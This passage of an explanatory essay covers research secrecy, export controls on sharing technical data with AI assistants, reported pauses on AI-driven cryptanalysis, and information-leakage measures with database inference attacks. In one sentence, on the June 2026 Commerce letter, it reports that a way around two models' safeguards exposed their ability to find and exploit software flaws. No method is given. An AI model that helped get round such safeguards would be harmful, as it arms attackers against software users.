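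Gorman received his doctorate in 2004. According to George Mason University's *On the Map*, none of the information was classified, and the concern was about his ability to report where the network might break down. The owners of the cables needed that information to fix the weak points. Suppressing the map would have made a competent attacker do some extra work, since the public websites were still there, but it would have denied the people responsible for the cables the analysis altogether. Suppression therefore looks more harmful than useful unless officials had reason to think an attack was close.

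### The NSA and the cryptographers

Cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret, has produced the longest-running dispute of this kind. Until the mid-1970s, the field belonged almost entirely to the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government. Then university mathematicians and computer scientists began publishing important results.

In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the professional society for electrical engineers, warning that papers at its coming conference might break arms export laws. The NSA said Meyer had written as a private citizen. The conference went ahead, but on legal advice Martin Hellman of Stanford University presented his students' papers himself so that they wouldn't bear the risk. In 1978 the government put secrecy orders on two patent applications, one of them from George Davida, a computer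 scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. After protests in the press, it lifted both orders within the year.

The agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then tried persuasion. At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a group of academics and agency staff in 1980 to find a compromise. In early 1981 the group recommended voluntary review before publication. Researchers would send their papers to the NSA, which could ask them to change or withhold material, but they could refuse. Davida, who sat on the group, dissented, arguing against any restraint on research outside the government.

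Many cryptographers sent their papers to the NSA, and the agency seldom objected. But the arrangement depended on everyone who held a copy cooperating. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. John Gilmore, a programmer who campaigned for free access to cryptography, obtained a copy and posted it on the internet, where far more people saw it than would have read it in a journal.

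Another secrecy order failed in January 1987. The US Army had the Patent Office impose it on a method for proving identity that three researchers in Israel had invented. They had already presented the method at conferences, so they were being told to keep secret something that much of their field had heard about. Officials withdrew the order within days.

These stories are a biased sample. If the NSA asked an author to leave out a paragraph and the author agreed, there would be no scandal and probably no record that outsiders could find. Restraint may therefore have worked more often than the famous cases suggest, particularly when officials asked early and only a few people knew the result.

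### Directive 189

The quarrels over cryptography reflected a wider worry that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel under the physicist Dale Corson concluded that open university research accounted for very little of the damaging leakage. The panel favoured staying ahead through faster research over trying to restrict access to results.

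President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, from September 1985, largely followed that advice. It covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to industrial development and design, whose results companies usually keep to themselves. When the government pays for fundamental research and national security requires control over the results, the directive makes classification the means of control. Agencies should consider whether to classify a project before they fund it. If they don't classify it, they may not restrict how researchers conduct or report it, except where a statute says otherwise. (Export law is the main exception, though it has its own exclusion for fundamental research.)

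Under the directive, researchers can find out before they start whether their work will be restricted, so they don't have to guess whether an official will later regard a harmless paper as part of a mosaic. But the government has to predict which projects will turn out to be dangerous, and Gorman's supervisors couldn't do that even for a project they were working on every day. The directive also doesn't protect Roos, because Pellworth pays for its own research and develops products with it.

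### The bird flu papers

This system was poorly suited to a case that arose in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* about how the H5N1 bird flu virus might become able to spread between mammals. The US National Institutes of Health had helped fund the research, and nobody had classified it.

The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the manuscripts. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board was trying to remove the key piece, much as Pellworth's lawyers did with the conference abstract. It could only advise, but the journals were willing to consider withholding the details as long as scientists who needed them for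 public health could still get them.

Nobody found a workable way to share the full text with only selected laboratories. Officials would have had to choose those laboratories from around the world and then rely on all of them to keep it private. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. Fouchier had described the work at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board gave its advice, and reviewers and colleagues had already seen drafts.

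At the end of March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and heard new evidence about the risks and benefits. It then reversed its position and backed publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in full, complained that the organisers had arranged the meeting to favour publication. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send the paper to an American journal, and he applied for one under protest. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

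Unlike Gorman's map, these papers reported new experiments, so they offer little evidence about assembling public facts, but better evidence about when to review research. By the time the board saw the manuscripts, the work was finished, dozens of people knew about it, and everyone else could tell from the public argument over what to remove that the missing part was valuable. In the same week as the reversal, the US government introduced a policy for reviewing such projects earlier.

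### December 2026

The NSA's latest dispute with cryptographers concerns results that AI models found. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which described new attacks in detail. None of the attacks affected systems in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk.

Later findings were more serious. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. They had promptly told the government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

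The statement did not mention a pause, but several news organisations reported one. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, relies on two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One dated Anthropic's pause to October. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported the request but thought it unclear whether every company had complied. On 8 December the NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). This broad denial doesn't quite rule out a request to pause work in one field. The request seems fairly well supported, but it is less certain how far each company complied.

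The NSA is also reportedly considering stricter rules, which Geo News says would include security clearances for sensitive work and a requirement to show the agency significant code-breaking results first. That requirement resembles the 1981 review system, except that it may not be voluntary. Reuters couldn't establish whether the government intended the rules to be binding or who would enforce them. One of its sources said some foreign cryptographers fear they could lose access to their own work if the government classifies it, which would bring something like the "born secret" rule to mathematics.

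Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, made the best-known case against slowing down research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She accepts that researchers should be careful about how they disclose a weakness in a system that people are using, and she welcomes closer coordination with security agencies, but she opposes slowing the research itself. People trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and a country that stops looking for weaknesses doesn't stop its adversaries from finding them. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

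Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, warned that limiting the search for vulnerabilities could leave businesses and the government more exposed. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees it.

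The strongest reason for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work, and a pause would delay the results there are to steal. Careful disclosure doesn't remove that risk, because thieves can take work before it is published. A short pause might also achieve more than the ban on Morland's article did, since very few organisations have models this capable, whereas anyone with a good library could repeat Morland's research.

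Even so, the advantage would not last long. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that a third could. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months and that Chinese models were, by some estimates, only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has used up most of the lead. It will probably fail to keep the mathematics secret, but it makes sense as a way to gain time to replace the vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027.

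The public warnings also revealed sensitive information. On 2 December the NSA urged a faster move to the newer standards. Anyone who read that announcement and the companies' statement learned that current models can find important weaknesses, and which family of systems does not share them. A rival of Pellworth's would learn something similar just from hearing that low-temperature firing works. The companies had little choice, since people won't replace their encryption without being told why, but the risk of revealing more may explain why they withheld even the dates of their discoveries.

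Some of the restrictions now apply to ordinary users. Both companies are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A mathematician may ask an assistant about an abstract problem without knowing that someone's encryption depends on that problem being hard to solve. If the assistant refuses without explanation, the mathematician won't know why, but explaining the refusal may reveal the connection.

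## What do export controls ask of someone who shares technical details with an AI?

Export law is more likely than classification to affect someone like Roos. It covers knowledge that belongs to companies and universities, and a person can break it without sending anything abroad.

The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which cover dual-use goods, software and knowledge. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. A compliance officer, who checks what a company or university may share, would start with the list of controlled items.

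### The control list and the "required" test

The Commerce Control List, in Supplement No. 1 to part 774, describes items mostly by what they can do. Many entries have a numerical threshold, so a fast version of a component may need a licence when a slow one doesn't. The list also has entries for "technology", which part 772 defines as information necessary to develop, produce, use or repair an item. One of these, 2E003.f, covers ways of applying protective coatings. If Pellworth were an American company, its compliance officer would check that entry first. Technology that no entry covers rarely needs a licence, unless it is going to an embargoed country, a blacklisted organisation or a forbidden use such as a weapons programme.

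Most technology entries control only the information that is "required" for a listed item. Part 772 limits this to the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". In the definition's example, product X is on the list if it operates at 400 megahertz or more. Techniques A, B and C get a manufacturer only to 399 megahertz, but adding D and E gets it to 400. Only D and E are "required", even though the manufacturer uses all five.

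This is close to Quist's keystone principle, since it protects only the decisive piece. It is harder to apply when there are substitutes. If either E or F would work alongside D, a manufacturer could argue that neither is peculiarly responsible, and the definition doesn't settle whether that's right.

In Roos's case, the test would probably cover the firing temperature and perhaps the choice of powder K. It wouldn't cover the 400 kilograms a month, which reveals Pellworth's plans but doesn't help anyone make the coating. Export controls therefore miss some of what a rival would most like to know. They might also apply earlier than Roos would expect, because nothing in the definition requires that a reader can tell what a number is for. Read literally, it might cover the 840 °C in a script with no mention of coatings, although a prosecutor would struggle to persuade a jury of that.

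### Published information and fundamental research

Technology can meet the "required" test and still fall outside the regulations. Under section 734.7, unclassified technology counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from a library, an open conference or a public website. The section also covers a manuscript that its author sends to co-authors, journal editors, reviewers or conference organisers in the hope of publishing it. It doesn't mention sending one to an AI assistant to correct the English. That omission may not matter, because the list of examples isn't exhaustive, but no rule clearly protects the author.

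Section 734.8 excludes technology from export controls if it arises from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish it, much as Directive 189 does for federally funded work. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor checks a draft for secrets it supplied or briefly delays publication to protect a patent. If the researchers accept other limits on what they can publish, they lose the exclusion for the restricted results. The exclusion covers only the research results, so a sponsor's confidential drawing can remain controlled even if the researchers will publish everything they learn from it.

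Whether a licence is needed therefore depends largely on whether the owner plans to publish. Researchers who intend to publish a measurement may discuss it with anyone, while a company that wants to keep the same measurement secret may need a licence to show it to one foreign engineer. This is because the government chose not to license ordinary scientific publication, and licensing the conversations that lead up to it would make little sense. The difference does seem backwards if the aim is to keep knowledge from adversaries.

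### Who receives the information

Section 734.13 treats sending technology out of the United States as an export. It also treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. American citizens, permanent residents and certain refugees do not count as foreign persons. Whether an export needs a licence depends on the country and on why the item is on the list.

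A language model isn't a person, so processing a prompt on an American server doesn't release anything to a foreigner. A foreign employee who could open the conversation but never does is probably not a problem either. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that BIS, in a 2016 rule, distinguished merely potential access from a release that reveals the technology. Sending the prompt to a server in another country, though, is an export even if nobody reads it.

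The user is usually the one responsible for complying with export controls. In a 2011 advisory opinion, the US Bureau of Industry and Security said that cloud companies don't export the data customers store on their machines, so they don't need deemed-export licences for foreign staff who maintain the systems. This may not protect an AI provider whose staff read conversations to improve its models, since it does more than host data.

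Section 734.18 has an exception for encrypted data. Sending or storing unclassified technology abroad is not an export if the sender encrypts it end to end to an approved standard and doesn't intentionally store it in Russia or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The data must stay encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party may have the means to decrypt it.

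This exception works for an encrypted file on a foreign server but is little help with an assistant. The connection to a chatbot is normally encrypted, but the provider has to decrypt the prompt before the model can read it. If the provider is a third party, the exception fails because the provider can decrypt the data. If the provider is the intended recipient, encryption protects the data in transit, but the provider may still not be allowed to receive it.

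### An engineer pastes in a table

In this fictional example, Maud Iversen is an engineer at Tarrow State, an American university, who tests pressure sensors for hot engines. Suppose the control list covers these sensors if their error stays below 0.5 per cent at 900 °C, and Iversen has found one that achieves 0.4 per cent because its ceramic layer is unusually thin. She pastes an unpublished table of thickness and error into a hosted assistant and asks it to fit a curve.

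The table is probably "required" technology because it shows how thin the layer has to be to get under the threshold. The figure of 0.4 per cent alone would show that such a sensor is possible, but not how to make one. If Iversen's grant leaves her free to publish and she plans to, the result comes from fundamental research and she can paste it wherever she likes. But if an engine company paid for the tests and can veto publication, the table is subject to the regulations, and whether she can paste it depends on what happens to it at the provider.

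Whether Iversen has exported anything can depend on where the provider processes her request and who sees it, even if she types exactly the same thing. If the server is in Ohio and only the model processes the table, she has exported nothing. If the provider sends the request to a server in Ireland, she has made an export to Ireland, which may need a licence. If a technician in California who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa opens the conversation to investigate a fault, that is a deemed export to China, which probably does need a licence.

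| Fact that affects the outcome | Can the assistant see it? |
|---|---|
| What the two columns measure, and at what temperature | Only if Iversen mentions it |
| Whether the sponsor can veto publication | No, unless she shares the contract |
| Whether she intends to publish | Only if she mentions it |
| Whether the result is already public | Partly, if it can search |
| Which country the server is in | Usually not |
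| The citizenship of any employee who opens the conversation | No |

An assistant with the full control list could still only guess whether Iversen was breaking the law. She could tell it about the sponsor and her publication plans, but she doesn't know who works for the provider. If she uses a reseller like the ones Dragos traced, even the company she pays may not know where her request ends up.

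### Arms regulations and the European rules

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military items and are stricter than the Commerce rules in several ways. They treat a release to a foreign person as an export to every country where that person has held citizenship or holds permanent residency, so a release to a French citizen who was born Iranian may count as an export to both France and Iran. Their exclusion for fundamental research, in section 120.34, covers work at accredited American universities but not at company laboratories. Their encryption exception is much like the one in the Commerce rules.

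EU Regulation 2021/821 covers dual-use items and has a nearly identical "required" test, since both lists draw on the same international agreement. It has no general equivalent of the deemed export. An engineer in Munich can usually show a controlled drawing to a Chinese colleague in person, but making it available electronically to someone outside the EU is an export. Separate controls apply to technical assistance for weapons and some military uses.

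The regulation exempts information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", meaning work not primarily directed at a practical aim. This research exemption is narrower than the American one, which includes applied research. That helps explain Fouchier's trouble with the Dutch government over the bird flu paper, since the government was enforcing an earlier version of the regulation with the same exemption. A Dutch court agreed in 2013 that he had needed a licence, but an appeal court later set the judgment aside on procedural grounds.

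### A compilation of published facts

Unlike the classification rules, the Export Administration Regulations have no provision for compilations. Technology that is published under section 734.7 is no longer subject to them, and gathering it into one document doesn't bring it back. An assistant that collects forty public papers on coatings and sends them to a user in Beijing is not exporting controlled technology, however useful the collection may be. (The user may still be on a blacklist, which is a separate problem.)

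Suppose the assistant works out from those papers that a certain powder would allow firing at 840 °C, and nobody has published this. The facts it used are public, but the conclusion isn't. On a plain reading of section 734.7, the conclusion could be controlled if it meets the "required" test, at least until someone publishes it. Export law thus treats Quist's clerk and expert much as his own rule does, but without any special doctrine about combining facts.

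The arms regulations go further. Section 124.1 may require an American who helps foreigners design or produce a weapon to get the State Department's approval, even if all the information used is in the public domain. Because it controls the expert's help, this is the closest thing in export law to a mosaic rule. It is easier to apply than the mosaic theory because officials can ask whom the expert helped and with what, instead of guessing what an adversary already knew.

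### The prosecution of J. Reece Roth

J. Reece Roth was a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee and an authority on plasma, or electrically charged gas. A local company had an Air Force contract to develop plasma devices for controlling the flight of drones, and Roth worked on it with graduate students, including Xin Dai, a Chinese citizen. The plan was to keep Dai away from the controlled data, but he gained access to it as the work went on. In 2006 Roth took project documents on a trip to China and had another emailed to him there.

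In September 2008 a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, wire fraud and exporting military technical data without a licence, and he later received a four-year prison sentence. Much of what he did would look ordinary in a university laboratory, such as sharing data with his student and taking his work with him when he travelled.

The government had to prove that Roth acted wilfully. On appeal, he argued that this meant proving he knew the data were on the US Munitions List, the military counterpart of the Commerce list. In 2011, the appeals court held that the government only had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful. There was good evidence that he did, as the university's export control officer had warned him about the data before he left for China.

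Roth's case is therefore a poor guide to unknowing leaks. Someone in Iversen's position who has no idea that the rules apply is unlikely to go to prison. But if an assistant told Iversen that her table might need a licence and she pasted in the next one anyway, a prosecutor could use the saved conversation against her.

Civil penalties are a bigger worry for someone who makes an honest mistake, because BIS can generally impose them without proving intent. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes how the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million after its compliance staff applied the wrong legal test to machines assembled in South Korea. BIS also accused the software company Cadence of having "reason to know" who its customer really was. The cases in the review concern high-value equipment, software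 and components, and none involves a chatbot. BIS is unlikely to start with one engineer's table when it is looking for cases like these.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

The rules so far concern what a user sends to an assistant. In June 2026 the Commerce Department also applied export controls to what foreign users receive from one.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The requirement covered foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that another American company had told officials about a way around the models' safeguards, which gave access to their full ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic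 considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models. It could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that a particular export now needs a licence. Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), but no earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

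Neither of the legal powers that Lutnick cited fits this case very well. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, section 744.22, concerns military-intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, so it doesn't explain why a Canadian needed a licence. Mayer Brown notes that the letter never identified which controlled items the models were "required" to develop, produce or use.

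### Is using a model remotely an export?

For years the department would have said no. BIS issued advisory opinions on cloud computing in 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS held that a company exported nothing by letting foreigners use software on an American server if they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Someone chatting with Claude receives answers but not the model's weights, the numbers that make it work.

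The Harvard Law Review essay considers the department's best available reply, which is that access to a model might amount to a slow release of the technology through distillation, where a rival sends the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay argues against this because the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the version a computer runs, as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Even if the department were right about distillation, that would justify restricting bulk use by competing laboratories, not cutting off a person who asks a few questions a day.

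Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued more narrowly that some of a model's answers could themselves be "technology" if they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. This theory describes disclosure by the answer in export-law terms, and it fits the existing rules much better. If an assistant gives a foreign user an unpublished step that is peculiarly responsible for a controlled performance level, the user has plainly received it. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, including their harmless answers.

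In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled items over a network. When Senators McCormick and Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025) stated that the existing statute "does not explicitly address" remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department needed new authority. That reading is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

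Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada and a customer of Anthropic, sued the US government over the shutdown on 23 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the export statute, and that the models and their answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

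### The position in December 2026

No court appears to have ruled on whether the restrictions were lawful before they were lifted. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. By early July he had withdrawn the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by them (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). He didn't concede that remote access was never an export, so the department can still claim that it is. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

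In November BIS did regulate remote access, but through the export of chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Chips are clearly exportable, so BIS did not have to call the use of a distant computer an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old cloud opinions without overturning them. The rule also removed the control-list entry for AI model weights, 4E091 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Biden administration had created that entry, but BIS never enforced it.

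The Senate does not appear to have passed the Remote Access Security Act. For now, a foreigner can generally use an American company's hosted model without an export licence, but the department could send another letter at any time. The June letter concerned what Anthropic could provide to foreigners, so Iversen is still responsible for the table she pasted in.

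## How can the risk of combination be measured?

The judges and officials in these disputes mostly relied on intuition to estimate how much a set of details revealed. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, offers a way to calculate it, at least when someone can specify the secret.

### Leakage in bits

Suppose an observer wants to know a secret, S, and has a list of its possible values with a probability for each. The observer's uncertainty about S is its entropy, H(S), measured in bits. Roughly, this is the number of yes-or-no questions the observer would need, on average, to find the answer. If there are sixteen equally likely values, H(S) is 4 bits, because four questions that each halve the list are enough. When some values are likelier than others, the formula is

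H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

where p(s) is the probability of the value s and the sum runs over the whole list.

Next the observer learns a detail, D, such as the temperature in a furnace script. Researchers who study how software gives away secrets define leakage as the resulting drop in uncertainty, which they call mutual information. With these letters, the definition in *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) is

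I(S; D) = H(S) − H(S | D)

where H(S | D) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the observer knows D.

Suppose a rival has narrowed Pellworth's process to sixteen equally likely recipes. The firing temperature is high or low, the powder is J or K, the furnace gas is argon or nitrogen, and the cooling is fast or slow. A script reveals the temperature, which leaves eight recipes. A question about suppliers reveals the powder, which leaves four, and an invoice for argon leaves two. Each detail leaks 1 bit, for a total of 3, so the rival needs only one more experiment to find the cooling speed.

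In this case, someone could measure how much each detail leaks separately and add up the results. The sum would be too high if the details overlapped. For example, if two scripts both reveal the temperature and each leaks 1 bit, together they still leak only 1 bit. An assistant that added them would count 2 bits and be too cautious, which is annoying but doesn't leak anything.

### Two zeros that make one

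The sum can also be too low. Pellworth has two plants, and each uses powder J or powder K. The rival doesn't know which, and treats the two choices as independent coin tosses. The secret is whether the plants use different powders, since that would suggest Pellworth is testing a new process at one of them.

| Northern plant | Southern plant | Different powders? |
|---|---|---|
| J | J | No |
| J | K | Yes |
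| K | J | Yes |
| K | K | No |

At first the rival gives "yes" a chance of one half, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the rival learns that the northern plant uses K, only the bottom two rows remain, one "yes" and one "no". The chance is still one half, so the leakage is zero. Learning only the southern plant's powder also leaks nothing. But a rival who learns both has only one row left and knows the secret.

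Each detail leaks zero bits alone, but the two together leak one bit, so Quist's argument that zeros can only sum to zero is wrong for information. Any filter that checks one detail at a time will therefore pass both. Checking pairs isn't enough either. If there were three plants and the secret was whether an odd number of them used powder K, any two details would leak nothing, but all three would reveal the secret. The same is true for any number of plants, so a reliable check has to consider everything the observer knows at once.

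Real details almost always leak some information. Roos's furnace script gives a rival a very faint hint about coatings, and the abstract gives a faint hint about temperatures. A filter strict enough to block such faint hints would block most of what engineers type.

### What one more detail adds

The useful quantity for an assistant in the middle of a conversation is marginal leakage, meaning what a new detail adds to those already out. For a second detail it is

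I(S; D₂ | D₁) = H(S | D₁) − H(S | D₁, D₂)

*On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) uses the standard term for marginal leakage, conditional mutual information. The marginal leakages of the details in a series always add up to the total leakage, but scores given to each detail separately may not.

Each detail's share of the total leak depends on the order in which the details are revealed. Whichever plant's powder is revealed first leaks nothing, and the other leaks the whole bit. With the two scripts that reveal the same temperature, the first leaks 1 bit and the second leaks nothing. Roos's April question about powder K may look like the mistake partly because she asked it last. If she had asked it in January, the March script might have caused the leak instead.

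Marginal leakage also depends on what the reader already knows. A salesman who delivers powder to the northern plant learns the secret from a sentence that mentions the southern one. A stranger learns nothing about the secret from the same sentence, and neither does a Pellworth manager, who already knew it. An assistant can therefore calculate a sentence's leakage only for a particular reader, and it has to guess what that reader knows.

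### Why bits are not harm

A maintenance log that shows which of 1,024 identical furnaces is in Pellworth's laboratory leaks 10 bits about a serial number that nobody wants. A rival would much rather know whether low-temperature firing works, even though that yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit.

Measuring leaks in bits can even rank secrets in the wrong order. If the rival thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that low-temperature firing works, the uncertainty is only 0.08 bits, because the rival is almost sure of the wrong answer. A full disclosure by Pellworth would therefore count as a leak of just 0.08 bits, less than a tenth of the information in a coin toss. The figure is so low because mutual information averages over every answer the secret might have had, and in 99 cases out of 100 the disclosure would only have confirmed what the rival already believed. *Quantifying information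 flow in interactive systems* (2019) identifies this averaging as the essential problem with the measure.

One alternative is min-entropy, which depends on the observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try. *Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations* (2019) notes that cryptographers use it extensively. Suppose one secret has 64 equally likely values, while another has one value with a probability of one half and 1,024 others that share the rest equally. Both have an entropy of 6 bits. But a single guess succeeds one time in 64 against the first secret and half the time against the second, so the second has a min-entropy of only 1 bit and is much less safe if one guess is all an attacker needs.

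A more flexible approach, g-leakage, lets the analyst specify how much each guess would be worth to the observer, given the true answer. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) shows how to bound the g-leakage of a whole system from the g-leakages of its parts. An assistant would ideally do something similar with the messages in a conversation. But the calculation requires the probability of each output for every possible secret, and nobody has those probabilities for what engineers type.

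*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* describes a limit on what an observer can gain that holds for any secret and any way of valuing guesses. The limit depends only on the outputs the system can produce, so an assistant could apply it without knowing what it is protecting. For example, a yes-or-no answer can at most double an observer's chance of guessing any secret. But the limit grows with the number of possible outputs, and an assistant can write an astronomical number of different paragraphs. For free text, the limit still holds but is too high to be useful.

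All of these measures also ignore how hard it is to draw the conclusion. In *NCSC Technical Report*, a 1996 survey for the US National Computer Security Center, Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues repeat an example from cryptography. An encrypted message leaks everything in theory, because someone who tried every possible key could usually read it, but nobody has time to try them all.

This gap is serious for disclosure by the answer. When the assistant tells the analyst what Pellworth is planning, it works only from public documents. An ideal reasoner with those documents would already know the conclusion, so the marginal leakage of the answer is zero, even though the analyst, who is not an ideal reasoner, has just learned something valuable.

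### What database designers found

Database designers faced the same difficulties in the 1970s, when organisations began to let people query confidential records by computer. Ashby and colleagues distinguish two problems. The inference problem is that users can deduce secret information from data they are allowed to see. The aggregation problem, which Quist wrote about, is that a collection of unclassified items can itself be secret, such as an intelligence agency's telephone book.

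*Inference and Cover Stories*, from a journal of the National Security Agency, gives an example of how a user can infer a confidential fact using only unclassified tables. An office's speciality in Russian is confidential, so the public record lists it only as "Language". The record also gives the office's real telephone number. A user can use the phone book to find who answers that number, then look up what those people studied and infer that the office specialises in Russian.

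Designers can often break a chain like this by hiding one link, much as Quist recommends. The telephone book is harder to protect. Ashby and colleagues point out that a designer must first know what the agency wants to hide, which might be the total number of staff or the names of a few special employees. They conclude that no general solution to the inference problem is possible, because no database can account for what its users know from elsewhere or how they reason. Many researchers avoided this problem by assuming that users know only what is in the database. That assumption is plainly untrue, but it makes the mathematics manageable.

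Statistical databases report only counts, totals and averages, and a common safeguard was to refuse any question about too few people. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that this hardly ever works. In its example, a college has twelve employees, and its database refuses questions about fewer than two people or more than ten. Dodd is the only female computer science professor, so the database won't give the total salary for that group. But it will give the total for all women, $90,000, and the total for women who are not computer science professors, $75,000. Subtracting the second from the first shows that Dodd earns $15,000.

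Denning and colleagues called the second group a tracker. They also found a general tracker that works against anyone in the database, and showed that nearly all databases have one that is easy to find. Raising the minimum group size enough to stop such attacks would leave the database able to answer almost no questions. *Secure Databases* (1979), published in the same journal issue, criticized even sophisticated access controls for keeping no history of what they had already given out. In the terms used above, these controls accounted for leakage but not marginal leakage.

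### Why small errors don't help enough

A database could instead give slightly wrong answers. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that small errors don't protect people if the database answers enough questions. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* explains the proof, which is simple enough to follow using a database of a hundred people as an example.

A database records whether each of 100 people has a certain illness. An attacker may ask how many people in any group have it, and each answer is wrong by at most 5. The attacker asks about every possible group, then picks any list of guesses whose count for each group is within 5 of the database's answer. That list must be right about at least 80 people. If it were wrong about 21 or more, it would either mark at least 11 ill people as healthy or mark at least 11 healthy people as ill. Suppose it marks 11 ill people as healthy. When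 asked about those 11, the database must have answered at least 6, but the list implies zero, so the attacker would have rejected it. The same argument applies if it marks 11 healthy people as ill.

This attack takes 2¹⁰⁰ questions, so nobody could carry it out. But Dinur and Nissim also found a practical version, in which the number of random questions grows only in proportion to the number of people in the database. It works if the errors in the answers are well below the square root of the number of people, which is 100 for a database of 10,000. In 2018 the US Census Bureau demonstrated a large reconstruction attack on census data, and as a result it used a stronger method of protecting the data in the 2020 census.

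### The privacy budget

Differential privacy adds random noise to each answer to limit how much any one person's record can affect the result. Adding or removing a record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a small number that the designer chooses. When ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so an observer can barely tell whether the person was in the data.

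The losses add up. Ten answers at 0.1 each have a combined ε of at most 1, which allows a factor of about 2.7. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares this to money. The designer sets a total budget and divides it among the questions, and a question that gets more of the budget gets a more accurate answer. (If the designer accepts a tiny chance of exceeding the limit, the noise in each answer has to grow only with the square root of the number of questions.)

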